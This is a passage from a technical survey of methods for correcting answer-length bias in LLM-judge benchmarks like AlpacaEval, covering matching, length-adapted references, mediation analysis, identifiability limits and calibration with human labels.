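Even when a model's answers have the same average length as the reference answers, matching within this tolerance discards more than four fifths of the verdicts. The remaining length bias is small by comparison. In the worked case from the AlpacaEval regression, where the equal-length win rate was 40.1%, the model would win 36.0% of the time at one edge of the tolerance and 44.4% at the other. These errors largely cancel if some of the remaining answers are longer than the reference answers and others are shorter.

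The larger danger is that the remaining instructions may differ from the ones removed. Two models are more likely to write equally long answers when the task fixes the length, as with a short piece of code, than when it asks for an essay. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of coding and essay instructions, and a model would win 60% of the coding comparisons and 30% of the essay comparisons at equal length. Its equal-length win rate is 45%. If 100 coding instructions and 25 essay instructions fall within the tolerance, the matched win rate is 54%, even though the judge has no length bias in this example. Weighting the two kinds of task by their original proportions brings the score back to 45%, but half of that score then depends on only 25 essays.

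Matching on length also leaves each model on a leaderboard with its own set of instructions. Scoring every model on only the instructions that appear in all the sets would make the comparison fair, but with dozens of models there might be no shared instructions.

*Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (2010) notes that matching methods generally don't use the outcomes to choose the matches. For a judge evaluation, this means fixing the tolerance before looking at the verdicts. Otherwise, a developer could try ten tolerances and report the one that gives the most flattering result. Matching first can also save money, because the lengths are known as soon as the models have answered, and the evaluator needs to pay for judgments only on the pairs that qualify.

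*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) matches on correctness and then checks length separately. It compares the reasoning of two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, using 600 pairs in which both versions had solved the problem or both had failed. Excluding ties and pairs on which repeated judgments disagreed left 247. After a correction for the judge's strong preference for the second position, the new version won 55.9% of these pairs. It won 49.9% where both answers were right and 64.6% where both were wrong. The paper reports that the pattern across lengths rules out a simple preference for longer reasoning. However, matching on correctness doesn't make the lengths equal, and 55.9% of 247 pairs is less than two standard errors above 50%.

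### New reference answers of the right length

There is no need to discard data if every instruction has a reference answer of the right length. Hu and colleagues (EMNLP, November 2025) built AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval, on this principle. Its references are the answers described earlier, which they had GPT-4 write in five length ranges. Each range spans 200 words, and together they cover 0 to 1,000 words, where most AlpacaEval answers fall.

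The prompt for these references described GPT-4 as an assistant that pays close attention to the requested length, and told it to reply only within the given number of words. To score a new model, the evaluator counts the words in each answer and asks the judge to compare it with the reference from the same interval. A 150-word answer is compared with the 0–200 reference, and a 650-word answer with the 600–800 one. Every instruction stays in the evaluation unless the model's answer to it exceeds 1,000 words.

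The intervals are wide enough that length can still affect the win rate within them. References in the 200–400 interval average 355 words, so a 250-word answer is typically about 100 words shorter than its reference. In Hu and colleagues' earlier results, GPT-4's win rate rose by about 13 points per 100 words between the two lowest intervals, though some of that increase came from better content. The lowest interval allows the largest relative differences in length, since a 20-word reply can face a reference of 150 words or more.

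Writing to a word count can also change an answer's quality. A model that must fill 900 words on a yes-or-no question will probably repeat itself, and one that must explain a proof in 150 words may leave out steps. Hu and colleagues list this among their limitations, and their figures suggest that it happens. They calculated AlpacaEval's LC win rate for each set of new references against the original ones. This rate should stay near 50% if only the length changed.

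| Interval in words | LC win rate of the new references |
|---|---|
| 0–200 | 43.8% |
| 200–400 | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 36.2% |

The regression has few answers near equal length for the shortest and longest sets, so some of this variation may be error in the regression. But if the longest references really are much weaker, a model could raise its AdapAlpaca score by writing 850 words instead of 750, because its answers would be compared with weaker references.

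Matching also stops an evaluation from penalising answers that are too long for the question. In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 preferred a very long answer to the shorter original reference, while people preferred the reference. Once the reference was long as well, GPT-4 and the people agreed on the winner. But the people's first preference suggests that this question needed a short answer, and a model gets no credit for giving one when both answers are long. Hu and colleagues report close agreement between GPT-4 and people on AdapAlpaca more generally, but those people also compared answers from the same length interval.

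### How much of a training gain is length

Hu and colleagues used AdapAlpaca to check how much of DPO's benefit comes from longer answers. They tested three sizes of TÜLU 2, a family of open chat models, before and after DPO.

| Model | AlpacaEval: before and after | Gain | AdapAlpaca: before and after | Gain | Average words: before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3.60%, 8.33% | 4.73 | 5.84%, 9.04% | 3.20 | 204, 283 |
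| 13B | 4.35%, 10.82% | 6.47 | 8.07%, 13.17% | 5.10 | 193, 277 |
| 70B | 7.34%, 15.67% | 8.33 | 10.94%, 17.90% | 6.96 | 184, 267 |

For the 70B model, DPO made the answers 45% longer and raised the win rate by 8.33 points on AlpacaEval and by 6.96 points at matched length. The difference of 1.37 points, about a sixth of the gain, may be due to length. For the 7B model, the same calculation gives about a third.

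But TÜLU's starting win rates differ between the two benchmarks. The original references average 364 words, so most of TÜLU's matched references are shorter and easier to beat. An equal improvement in log-odds adds more percentage points when the starting win rate is closer to 50%. If DPO had improved the 70B model's log-odds by as much on AdapAlpaca as on AlpacaEval, its win rate would have risen from 10.9% to about 22.4% instead of 17.9%. Measured in log-odds, the gain on AdapAlpaca is smaller than on AlpacaEval by about a third for the 70B model and nearly half for the 7B model.

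The wide intervals could bias the result in the other direction. Before DPO, the 70B model's answers average 184 words. An answer of that length falls in the lowest interval, where the references average 146. After DPO, its answers average 267 words, which falls in the next interval, where the references average 355. So an answer of average length is 38 words longer than the average reference in its interval before DPO and 88 words shorter after it. This difference would make DPO's gain at truly equal length look smaller than it is. The size of the effect depends on how the answers are distributed across the intervals, which can't be determined from the averages.

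Sampling error is also large compared with the difference between the two gains. A win rate of 17.9% on 805 instructions has a standard error of about 1.4 points if each verdict counts as a win or a loss. The gain is smaller on AdapAlpaca at all three sizes, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the three results aren't independent because they share the same instructions and judge. The experiment is good evidence that DPO did more than lengthen TÜLU's answers, since the judge still preferred the trained models when the references were of roughly similar length. But we can't tell from it whether length accounts for a sixth of the gain, a third or some other share.

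### When a model has no answers of the right length

Stratification and matching also need the positivity condition described earlier, often called overlap. If every answer is at least 500 characters longer than the reference, the shorter bin of the length-balanced win rate is empty, so its average is undefined, and matching within a tolerance of 200 characters keeps no pairs. The AlpacaEval regression still extrapolates an LC win rate from the same verdicts.

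An empty bin shows that there isn't enough data to answer the question. Merging it with its neighbour hides this gap and brings back a large length difference within the merged bin. An evaluator can narrow the question instead. *Developing and Applying the Propensity Score to Make Causal Inferences* describes a study that sorted schools into seven strata and dropped the lowest because the comparison group had no matches there, so the result applied only to schools in the other six. Similarly, an evaluator can report how a model does when its answers are 500 to 1,000 characters longer than the reference, without claiming to know how it would do at equal length.

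AdapAlpaca restores the overlap by changing the length of the reference. Its score measures how the model compares with GPT-4 at the model's own length, while the LC win rate estimates how it would compare at the reference model's length. The two scores can differ even when the judge is unbiased. For example, a model that writes excellent long reports but poor summaries deserves a high score at its own length and a low one at the length of a short reference.

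### Matching first, then regression

The methods work well together. An evaluator can keep the comparisons that roughly match in length, fit a regression to those alone and use it to remove the small length difference that remains. The regression then has much less to correct, so errors in its slope do less harm. If the win rate rises by $\beta$ points per character, the regression estimates $\hat\beta$ and the answers are on average $\bar d$ characters longer than the references, the error in the adjustment is

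$$(\hat\beta-\beta)\,\bar d$$

Suppose the true slope is 1 point per 100 characters and the regression estimates 2. If the model's answers are 900 characters longer on average, the regression subtracts 18 points instead of 9. If matching with a tolerance of 500 characters reduces the average difference to 150 characters, the regression subtracts 3 points instead of 1.5, so the error falls from 9 points to 1.5. The tolerance can be much wider than in matching alone, which keeps more of the instructions, because the regression adjusts for the remaining length difference.

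*Bridging Stratification and Regression Adjustment* (2025) makes the same argument for randomised experiments. Stratifying first helps even researchers who plan to use regression, because the fitted model is always imperfect and its errors matter less when the groups are already similar.

*The Use of Matched Sampling and Regression Adjustment to Remove Bias* (Rubin, 2006; first published in 1973) compared matching, regression and the two combined for observational data in which the outcome follows a curve instead of a straight line. Matching and regression each usually reduced bias alone, and regression on matched samples generally left the least. However, both matching and regression sometimes increased the bias when the matching variable had a different variance in the two groups. Models can differ in how much their answer lengths vary, so evaluators should compare the spread of lengths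 as well as the average.

To control for formatting as well as length, an evaluator has to match on several variables at once. Rubin (1978), in *Using Multivariate Matched Sampling and Regression to Control Bias in Observational Studies*, matched cases by Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far apart two cases are on several variables, adjusting for the variables' spread and correlations. He then applied regression to the differences within each matched pair. An evaluator could do the same with length, headings and lists, but close matches become rarer with each added variable, and 805 instructions may not provide enough of them.

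## When length goes together with quality

Regression, stratification and matching all use a model's results on some answers to estimate how its other answers would have scored at a different length. They therefore all assume that, apart from the effect of length on the judge, a model's long answers compare as well with the reference answers as its short ones do.

The assumption fails if a model's longer answers also tend to be better. Suppose a model answers most questions in a paragraph but writes out its reasoning on the problems it can solve. Its long answers win more often partly because the judge favors length and partly because they are more often correct. A regression attributes both advantages to length. Matching discards many of the long answers, including wins that came from better reasoning.

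### Mediators, confounders and direct effects

Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, a variable that carries part of a model's effect on the verdict, although they also call it a confounder in places. Li and colleagues call it a confounder throughout. Both teams add length to the regression formula, so the regression is much the same either way. But if length is a mediator, the most important confounders are factors that influence both length and the verdict. Worked reasoning is one, because it can make an answer both longer and better. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't account for unobserved factors of this kind.

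The controlled direct effect can be written with $Y(m,d)$, the verdict the judge would give if model $m$'s answer had length difference $d$ from the reference answer. For the evaluated model $m$ and the reference model $b$, the effect at length difference $d$ is

$$\text{CDE}(d)=E[Y(m,d)]-E[Y(b,d)]$$

where $E$ is the average over instructions. At $d=0$ the second term is 50%, because the reference model is then competing with its own answers. The controlled direct effect is therefore the equal-length win rate minus 50 points.

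According to *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015*, estimating this effect requires that there be no uncontrolled confounding between the exposure (here the choice of model) and the outcome (the verdict), or between the mediator (answer length) and the outcome. AlpacaEval's design meets the first condition, because every model is given the same instructions and evaluated against the same reference answers by the same judge. The design doesn't guarantee the second, because answer lengths aren't assigned but depend on how each model responds to the instruction.

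VanderWeele (2016), in *Mediation Analysis*, stresses that the second condition matters even in a randomised trial, because the trial randomises the treatment but not the mediator. His example is a trial of cognitive behavioural therapy. The therapy reduced symptoms of depression, but patients who received it also took more antidepressants, so the researchers wanted to know whether the drugs explained the improvement. A regression of symptoms on therapy and antidepressants suggested that antidepressants made depression worse. The likely reason is that people in more difficult circumstances were more depressed and more likely to take the drugs.

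The same thing can happen with length. If a model rambles on instructions it doesn't understand, its longest answers will tend to lose, and the regression may find no preference for length in a judge that has a strong one.

Worked reasoning is a further problem because it also depends on the model. If the regression leaves it out, the regression attributes its effect to length. If the regression includes it as another variable, the adjusted score compares the models as if they had reasoned equally well, so the better one loses credit for its reasoning. VanderWeele lists the absence of such factors as a separate condition for the usual regression estimates and notes that handling them takes more complicated methods. When the conditions fail, it may still be possible to bound the effect, as *Controlled direct and mediated effects* (VanderWeele, 2011) does. A leaderboard could in principle publish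 such a range instead of a single LC win rate.

Even a correct estimate applies only at the chosen length. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that the controlled direct effect varies with the level of the mediator if exposure and mediator interact. AlpacaEval allows for this interaction by giving each model its own slope for length. Suppose model A has a model term of −0.4 and a slope of 0.9, and model B has −0.2 and 0.3. When both match the reference model's length, B has the higher win rate, 45.0% to 40.1%. When both write one standard deviation more than the reference model, A leads by 57.1% to 50.7%.

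### What the fitted slope contains

A little algebra shows what the adjustment removes. To keep it simple, let the log-odds of winning rise in a straight line with the length difference $d$, instead of along AlpacaEval's tanh curve. Suppose that the judge's bias adds $c$ to the log-odds per unit of length difference, and that the quality of the model's answers, relative to the references, also rises by $a$ per unit. If $\theta$ is the model's advantage at equal length, then

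$$\text{log-odds of winning}=\underbrace{\theta+a\,d}_{\text{quality}}+\underbrace{c\,d}_{\text{bias}}=\theta+(a+c)\,d$$

The regression has only the verdicts and the lengths, so the slope it finds is $a+c$. Setting $d$ to zero then removes both parts. With an average length difference of $\bar d$, the average log-odds are:

| Score | Average log-odds |
|---|---|
| Before adjustment | $\theta+(a+c)\,\bar d$ |
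| With only the bias removed | $\theta+a\,\bar d$ |
| After setting the length difference to zero | $\theta$ |

The error is the difference between the last two rows, $a\bar d$. If $a$ is positive, a model that writes more than the reference model scores too low, and one that writes less scores too high. If $a$ is negative, as with the rambling model, the adjustment is too weak. If $a=-c$, the fitted slope is zero, so the regression leaves the score unchanged and all the bias remains.

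Stratification has the same problem, even though it doesn't use the formula. Both $a$ and $c$ make the win rate rise from the shortest bin to the longest, and weighting the bins symmetrically cancels both effects.

In AlpacaEval, $a$ describes how quality varies among one model's own answers. A model that reasons equally well on every instruction still gets credit for it, because the model term captures a constant advantage. The instruction term also captures differences in quality that follow the reference model's strengths and weaknesses. The error comes from the remaining variation in quality, for example when a model is unusually good at some tasks and writes more on them.

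### Why comparisons can't separate quality from bias

We might hope to separate $a$ from $c$ by collecting more verdicts or analysing them differently. Xu and colleagues prove that this is impossible when a judge compares a pool of answers, each with its own unknown quality and one fixed length. Their formula for the probability $P$ that the judge prefers A, shown first, to B is

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\theta_A-\theta_B+c\,(x_A-x_B)+\kappa$$

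Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the qualities of the two answers, $x$ is a feature such as length, and $\kappa$ is the judge's preference for whichever answer comes first. In the experiments, $x$ is 1 for an elaborated answer and 0 for a terse one.

For the proof, pick any number $\delta$, add $\delta x_i$ to the quality of every answer $i$, and lower the bias from $c$ to $c-\delta$. The part of the formula without $\kappa$ becomes

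$$\underbrace{\theta_A-\theta_B+\delta\,(x_A-x_B)}_{\text{quality difference}}+\underbrace{c\,(x_A-x_B)-\delta\,(x_A-x_B)}_{\text{bias}}$$

The $\delta$ terms cancel, so the predictions for every pair stay the same. For example, suppose a judge prefers a long answer to a short one 73% of the time, which is a log-odds advantage of 1. Many combinations of quality and bias fit this result equally well:

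| Assumed bias toward the long answer | Quality of the long answer | Quality of the short answer | Predicted chance that the long answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 73% |

The long answer is better in the first row and worse in the last. Comparisons with other answers don't help, because the same substitution works for all of them at once. The comparisons can determine an answer's apparent quality, $\theta_i+cx_i$, up to a constant shared by all answers, but not $\theta_i$ and $c$ separately. They can also determine $\kappa$ if the judge sees pairs in both orders.

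Xu and colleagues confirmed this on real verdicts by fixing $c$ at different values, refitting everything else each time and recording the log-likelihood, which measures how well the formula fits. A difference of one nat, the unit of log-likelihood used here, means that the verdicts are about 2.7 times as probable under one value of $c$ as under another. On all 48 pools, from four judges, the log-likelihood changed by 0.0000 nats. The pools ranged from 240 to 6,320 comparisons, so even 26 times as much data gave no information about the bias.

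Software will still print an estimate of $c$ if it uses a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible before seeing the data. In Xu and colleagues' method, the priors pull all the qualities and the bias toward zero, which leads to

$$\hat c=\frac{\lambda N\,\text{Cov}(\phi,x)}{\lambda N\,\text{Var}(x)+1/\tau^2}$$

where $\phi$ is apparent quality, $N$ is the number of answers, $\lambda$ is the strength of the prior on quality and $1/\tau^2$ is the strength of the prior on bias. With a weak prior on bias, this is just the slope from regressing apparent quality on length. At their usual settings ($N=30$, $\lambda=1$, $1/\tau^2=0.1$, and half the answers elaborated), the prior on bias reduces the slope by only about 1%.

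The estimate therefore assumes that true quality is unrelated to length and treats any rise in apparent quality with length as bias. Huang and colleagues make the same assumption when they subtract a LOWESS curve from reward scores. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that statisticians have long known that the effect of a fixed feature of each item can't be separated from a free quality term for each item. They object that people who correct LLM judges report the result as if they had measured the bias.

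### Why AlpacaEval can still estimate a slope

AlpacaEval's formula avoids this exact impossibility because it has one general term for each model rather than a separate quality for each answer. The length difference from the reference varies across a model's 805 answers, so a change in the slope changes the predictions in a way the model term can't undo, unless the length differences are nearly constant. Arena's ratings work similarly, since a model has the same strength in every battle while its answers vary in length.

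But no model answers all 805 instructions equally well. The formula attributes some of this variation to instruction difficulty and treats the rest as noise unrelated to length. If it gave each answer its own quality term, we could again raise the quality of the long answers, lower the slope and get the same predictions. AlpacaEval can determine the slope only by assuming that $a$ is zero once the instruction term is included. More verdicts of the same kind will make the slope more precise but won't test that assumption.

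### When correction helps and when it does harm

The assumption holds in the pools where Xu and colleagues made elaboration unrelated to quality. With the correction, five cheap judges with a clear bias toward elaboration found 20 to 32 percentage points more of the five best answers in these pools. Only two of the judges had enough pools (ten each) for a meaningful significance test, and both gains were significant. A simpler method that subtracts the part of the score predicted by length did equally well, finding 85% of the best answers on average.

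The correction helped little, and sometimes did harm, when the judge had little bias. With the correction, the share of the best answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 found fell from 93% to 87%. In a simulation with an unbiased judge, the share fell from 86% to 79% because the method estimated a bias that didn't exist and subtracted it.

Results on existing datasets depended on whether longer answers really were better. The table repeats the LLMBar results for comparison. Recall is the share of the truly best items that the method put at the top.

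| Dataset | Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, Neighbor set | Agreement with people | 58% | 86% |
| LLMBar, Manual set | Agreement with people | 63% | 80% |
| LLMBar, Natural set | Agreement with people | 94% | 93% |
| SummEval | Recall of the best summaries | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Nectar | Recall of the best two of seven answers | 0.58 | 0.52 |

Neighbor and Manual are LLMBar's deliberately misleading sets. On Neighbor, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer in 40% of pairs and people preferred it in 13%. On Natural, GPT-4o-mini preferred it in 55% of pairs and people in 56%, so there was almost no excess preference for length to remove.

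The large improvement on Neighbor is less impressive when compared with always choosing the shorter answer. If people preferred the longer answer in 13% of pairs, that rule would agree with them about 87% of the time, ignoring ties. The corrected judge agreed with them 86% of the time. Its correction used human labels, so it may have learned little more than to choose the shorter answer. The result shows that labels can reveal a misleading preference for length, but it doesn't show that the judge's verdicts still added anything beyond length.

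For SummEval and Nectar, Xu and colleagues used the version without labels, which assumes that quality is unrelated to length. In SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries scored for quality by humans, longer summaries tended to score higher. The correction therefore removed some of their real advantage, though this result covers only 20 articles. Nectar's rankings come from GPT-4, which ranks detailed answers higher. The correction reduced agreement with GPT-4's rankings, but this is weaker evidence of harm because those rankings may partly reflect length bias.

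To see where the correction stops helping, Xu and colleagues simulated judges while varying the correlation between quality and length. The benefit fell steadily as the correlation rose and turned into a loss at a correlation of about 0.45 to 0.5 in their standard setting. The turning point moved with the conditions:

| Condition varied | Values | Correlation at which correction starts to hurt |
|---|---|---|
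| Strength of the judge's bias | 0.5, 1, 2, 3 | 0.22, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 |
| Number of answers in the pool | 15, 30, 60 | 0.22, 0.50, 0.52 |

A strongly biased judge makes larger errors before correction, so the correction can remove more of the real quality differences from the scores and still improve the ranking. These numbers can't serve as a general rule, and an evaluator with only the judge's verdicts doesn't know the correlation between true quality and length anyway.

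### Writing the same content at two lengths

One way to measure $c$ separately is to have the judge compare a terse and an elaborated version of the same content. The two versions have the same quality, so $\theta$ cancels, and the log-odds that the judge prefers the elaborated version are $c+\kappa$ when that version comes first and $c-\kappa$ when it comes second. Averaging the two log-odds gives $c$. For example, if a judge with no position preference picks the elaborated version 73% of the time, $c$ is about 1.

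Xu and colleagues built pools in which every set of statements appears in both forms. They analysed the same verdicts twice, once giving the two forms separate qualities and once giving them the same quality. The table shows how much the log-likelihood changed as they moved $c$ by up to 1 on either side of its estimate.

| Contents, each in two versions | Separate qualities | Shared quality |
|---|---|---|
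| 8 | 0.0 nats | 10.8 nats |
| 15 | 0.0 nats | 30.8 nats |
| 25 | 0.0 nats | 75.3 nats |
| 40 | 0.0 nats | 172.7 nats |

With 40 contents, the verdicts are about $10^{75}$ times as probable under the best value of $c$ in this range as under the worst. The comparisons are the same in both columns, so all the information comes from knowing that the two versions are equally good. A strong prior on quality can still pull the estimate of $c$ toward zero, but this error shrinks with more data or a weaker prior.

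In this experiment, the researchers knew the answers were equal in quality because the elaborations added no content. Ordinary answers are harder to lengthen without changing something else, so Reber and colleagues rewrote each answer twice. The measured bias also applies only to the kind of text the evaluator added. A judge that gives higher scores for authoritative-sounding clauses may not raise them as much for repetition or extra examples.

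Within those limits, the method could help with AlpacaEval's problem. The regression estimates $a+c$, and comparing paired versions of the same answers would give an estimate of $c$ in the same units of length. Subtracting $c$ would leave $a$, the part of the slope that reflects quality. The evaluator could then remove only the bias, and the model would keep credit for answers that are longer because they are better.

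### Letting a few trusted labels decide

A cheaper option is to leave the correction off unless a small set of trusted labels supports it. Each label marks the better answer in a pair and can come from a person or a stronger judge. In Xu and colleagues' version, the evaluator switches the correction on only if the corrected ranking agrees with these labels at least as well as the original one. As written, this rule would also switch it on after a tie, which should be common with five labels, but the very low rates in the table suggest that the tests required an improvement.

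They tested the rule on pools where length was misleading and on pools where it was a legitimate sign of quality, drawing 100 random sets of labels for each pool.

| Trusted labels | Switched on where length was misleading | Wrongly switched on, out of 6,000 decisions | Best answers found where length was misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 2 | 67% |
| 10 | 34% | 0 | 70% |
| 20 | 49% | 0 | 73% |
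| 40 | 59% | 0 | 76% |
| 60 | 51% | 0 | 74% |

With ten or more labels, the rule never switched the correction on where it would do harm, but the 6,000 decisions came from only 60 pools, so the true share of pools with such a failure could be as high as 6%. Even with 40 labels, the rule left the correction off in about two in five of the cases where it would help. Always correcting in those pools would have found 85% of the best answers.

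At July 2026 prices, 40 labels from a strong judge cost about $0.14, ten times the $0.014 that Xu and colleagues spent to judge one pool with GPT-4o-mini. If the same decision applies to 100 pools, the labels bring the total to only 1.1 times the cost of using GPT-4o-mini alone. Judging every pool with GPT-5.1 would cost about $0.28 per pool.

The cheap judge is less attractive than Xu and colleagues' comparison of these costs suggests. They assume it would find 89% of the best answers, close to GPT-5.1's 93%, but it reached 89% with the correction on, and the rule often leaves the correction off. Reusing a decision is also safe only while the relation between length and quality stays the same, so a decision made for factual questions may be wrong for essays.

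Labels from a strong judge raise the same problem as Nectar. If that judge also favours length, its labels will tend to favour the uncorrected ranking, and the correction will stay off. Human labels cost more and can have the same bias, but they are better for predicting what people prefer.

### Calibrating against human labels

Human labels can also correct the win rate without any estimate of the effect of length. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that medical researchers developed for imperfect screening tests. It needs two properties of the judge:

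- **Sensitivity** ($q_1$) is the probability that the judge prefers the evaluated model's answer when people do.
- **Specificity** ($q_0$) is the probability that the judge prefers the other answer when people do.

If people prefer the evaluated model's answers in a share $w$ of comparisons, the judge's expected win rate is

$$p=q_1w+(1-q_0)(1-w)$$

The first term counts the wins on which judge and people agree, and the second counts the wins that the judge awards by mistake. Solving for $w$ gives the corrected win rate:

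$$w=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

If the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and its win rate is 60%, the corrected win rate is $0.3/0.6$, or 50%. In practice, the evaluator estimates sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set that people have also labelled. The formula works only if the judge does better than chance, since otherwise the denominator is zero or negative.

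This method estimates how often people would prefer the model's answers at their actual lengths, which is a different quantity from the LC win rate. It keeps the credit for longer answers that are better, so it avoids the over-correction shown in the earlier algebra. But it also keeps any preference people have for length itself.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on six models in Chatbot Arena, using human votes as the truth and GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. They calibrated on a random tenth of the pairs, tested on the rest, and repeated this 100 times. The correction reduced the average bias for all six models, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is too wide to rank models of similar strength.

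If people have to label some answers anyway, the evaluator could skip the judge and compute a win rate from the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected estimate varies less than the human-only estimate, assuming that the judge can evaluate an unlimited number of answers. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%. At 90%, the corrected estimate varies less for true win rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it in a separate test on AlpacaEval, so whether a judge helps depends on the task too.

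A popular alternative, prediction-powered inference, adds the average gap between human and judge verdicts in the calibration set to the judge's win rate. It is often more precise, but it can fail if the true win rate in the calibration set differs from that of the model being evaluated. For example, the same judge might be calibrated on a set where people prefer the model's answers 75% of the time. The judge's two kinds of error cancel there, so its win rate is also 75% and the gap is zero. For a new model with a true win rate of 50%, the judge's win rate is 60%, and adding a gap of zero leaves the estimate at 60%. The formula with sensitivity and specificity gives the correct 50%.

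Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this formula assumes the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new answers as on the calibration set. Length can break this assumption. Suppose the new model is verbose and the judge favours long answers, so that the judge's sensitivity rises to 95% and its specificity falls to 50%. If the true win rate is 50%, the measured win rate is 72.5%. Correcting with the old rates of 90% and 70% gives about 71%, which removes almost none of the error.

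Lee and colleagues suggest estimating sensitivity and specificity separately for short and long answers, correcting each group and then combining the results. For pairwise comparisons, the groups should depend on the length difference, because a long answer has no length advantage over an equally long one. Each group needs enough of its own human labels. With the original error rates and a judge's win rate of 30%, a single group needs about 200 labels to narrow the confidence interval to less than 10 points.

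## The methods compared on the same answers

An evaluator can calculate a raw win rate, a length-balanced win rate, a matched win rate and a regression estimate from the same answers and verdicts, and get four different scores. We can't tell directly from real data which score is closest to the truth, because nobody observes the equal-length win rate. An invented example lets us compare each score with the true rate, because we choose that rate ourselves.

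### An example with a known answer

Suppose a model is exactly as good as the reference model but writes longer answers to most instructions. Its true equal-length win rate is 50%. For judge A, the log-odds of a win equal the length difference, measured on a suitable scale. Judge B adds 1 to the log-odds when an answer is much longer than the reference answer, and otherwise ignores length.

| Scaled length difference | Share of instructions | Win rate, judge A | Win rate, judge B |
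|---|---|---|---|
| +0.8 | 60% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| +0.2 | 20% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| −0.2 | 15% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| −0.8 | 5% | 31.0% | 50.0% |

Case C has the same verdicts as judge A, but only half of the slope is bias. The other half comes from better content, which would remain if someone trimmed the long answers to the reference length. The log-odds at equal length are therefore half the scaled difference, so the true equal-length win rate is 55.6%.

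The regression here is linear in the scaled difference and has no penalties or instruction term. The standard errors are for judge A on 805 instructions, with each verdict counted as a win or a loss.

| Method | Judge A | Judge B | Case C | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True equal-length win rate** | **50.0%** | **50.0%** | **55.6%** | |
| Raw win rate | 60.7% | 63.9% | 60.7% | 1.7 points |
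| Length-balanced | 53.5% | 58.7% | 53.5% | 2.2 points |
| Four bins, equal weights | 50.0% | 55.8% | 50.0% | 2.4 points |
| Matched within 0.2 | 50.7% | 50.0% | 50.7% | 3.0 points |
| Regression | 50.0% | 54.5% | 50.0% | 2.5 points |
| Matching, then regression | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 3.0 points |

With judge A, the regression is exactly right because its formula describes how the judge behaves. The length-balanced win rate is 3.5 points too high because the model's longer answers exceed the reference length by 0.65 on average, while its shorter ones fall short by only 0.35, so the effects of length don't cancel. Matching comes within a point of the true value but keeps only about 282 of the 805 comparisons (35%).

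With judge B, the regression's estimate is 4.5 points too high because it fits a line to a step. The best line has a slope of 0.91 and a model term of 0.18. It predicts a win rate of 58.9% for answers slightly longer than the reference and 36.7% for much shorter ones, but the true win rate is 50% in both cases. An evaluator can find this kind of error by comparing the regression's predictions with the actual win rate in each length bin. With 161 slightly longer answers, the standard error in that bin is about 3.9 points, so a gap of nine points would be hard to overlook.

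Matching gives the right answer for judge B because it uses only comparisons in which length has no effect. Fitting a regression to the matched comparisons works for both judges and is almost as precise as matching alone.

In case C, every adjusted win rate is too low. The length-balanced win rate comes closest, but only because the length bias it leaves in happens to offset some of the real quality it removes. The verdicts in case C are identical to judge A's, so only outside information, such as human labels, could reveal the problem.

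*Play Favorites* (2025) gives a real example that resembles case C. The paper tests whether LLM judges favour their own answers, and its regression includes a term for each judge to control for answer length. The judges' scores rose with length, but this relation effectively disappeared once the regression included scores from human raters. So the judges' preference for longer answers largely matched the human raters'. The longer answers may have been better, or people and judges may share a taste for length. In either case, a correction that used only the judges' scores would have removed an advantage that the human raters also recognised.

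### Four scores for the AlpacaEval leaderboard

Dubois and colleagues compared their regression with three other ways of scoring the same AlpacaEval verdicts. One, the length-normalized win rate, divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference. They tried several functions and kept a logistic one, which worked best.

| Score | Correlation with Arena | Gameability | Gain from truncation attack |
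|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0 points |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 points |
| Length-normalized | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 points |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 points |

Gameability is the relative spread across the concise, standard and verbose prompts, as before. The last column shows how much the truncation attack on GPT-4's answers raises each score above the raw win rate.

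The LC win rate does better than the length-balanced one on all three measures. The choice between the LC and length-normalized win rates is less clear, because normalization resists the attack better. Dubois and colleagues preferred the regression partly because its result is still a win rate, whereas dividing by a function of length can produce a score above 100%. For example, if the divisor for a very brief model were 0.8, a raw win rate of 90% would become 112.5%.

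The correlations are Spearman's, computed over 38 models. A correlation of 0.94 means that a model's two ranks typically differ by about 3.8 places (root-mean-square), and 0.98 means about 2.2 places. This is a useful improvement, but its bootstrap p-value is 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The differences between the three corrected scores are even smaller, and 38 models are too few to rank those scores with confidence.

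The scores also depend on the judge. Dubois and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large judge five of the same models. GPT-4 (0613) scored 30.2% with GPT-4 Preview as the judge, 20.5% with Claude 3 Opus and 34.3% with Mistral Large, but all three judges ranked the five models in the same order.

### What agreement with Arena can show

Arena's voters may also favour long answers, so a correction that removed all length bias could agree less well with Arena than one that left in as much bias as the voters have. The rise from 0.94 to 0.98 suggests that GPT-4 Preview favoured length more strongly than the voters did and that the regression brought the two closer together, but it doesn't show that no length bias remains.

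Huang and colleagues compared their rankings with two versions of Arena's August 2024 ranking, one of them controlled for length. Rankings from the LC regression and from their own corrections usually agreed better with the length-controlled version. We would expect this if the corrections remove a preference that is also present in Arena's votes. However, if the corrections and Arena's length control penalise the same good long answers, the rankings will agree better without being more accurate.

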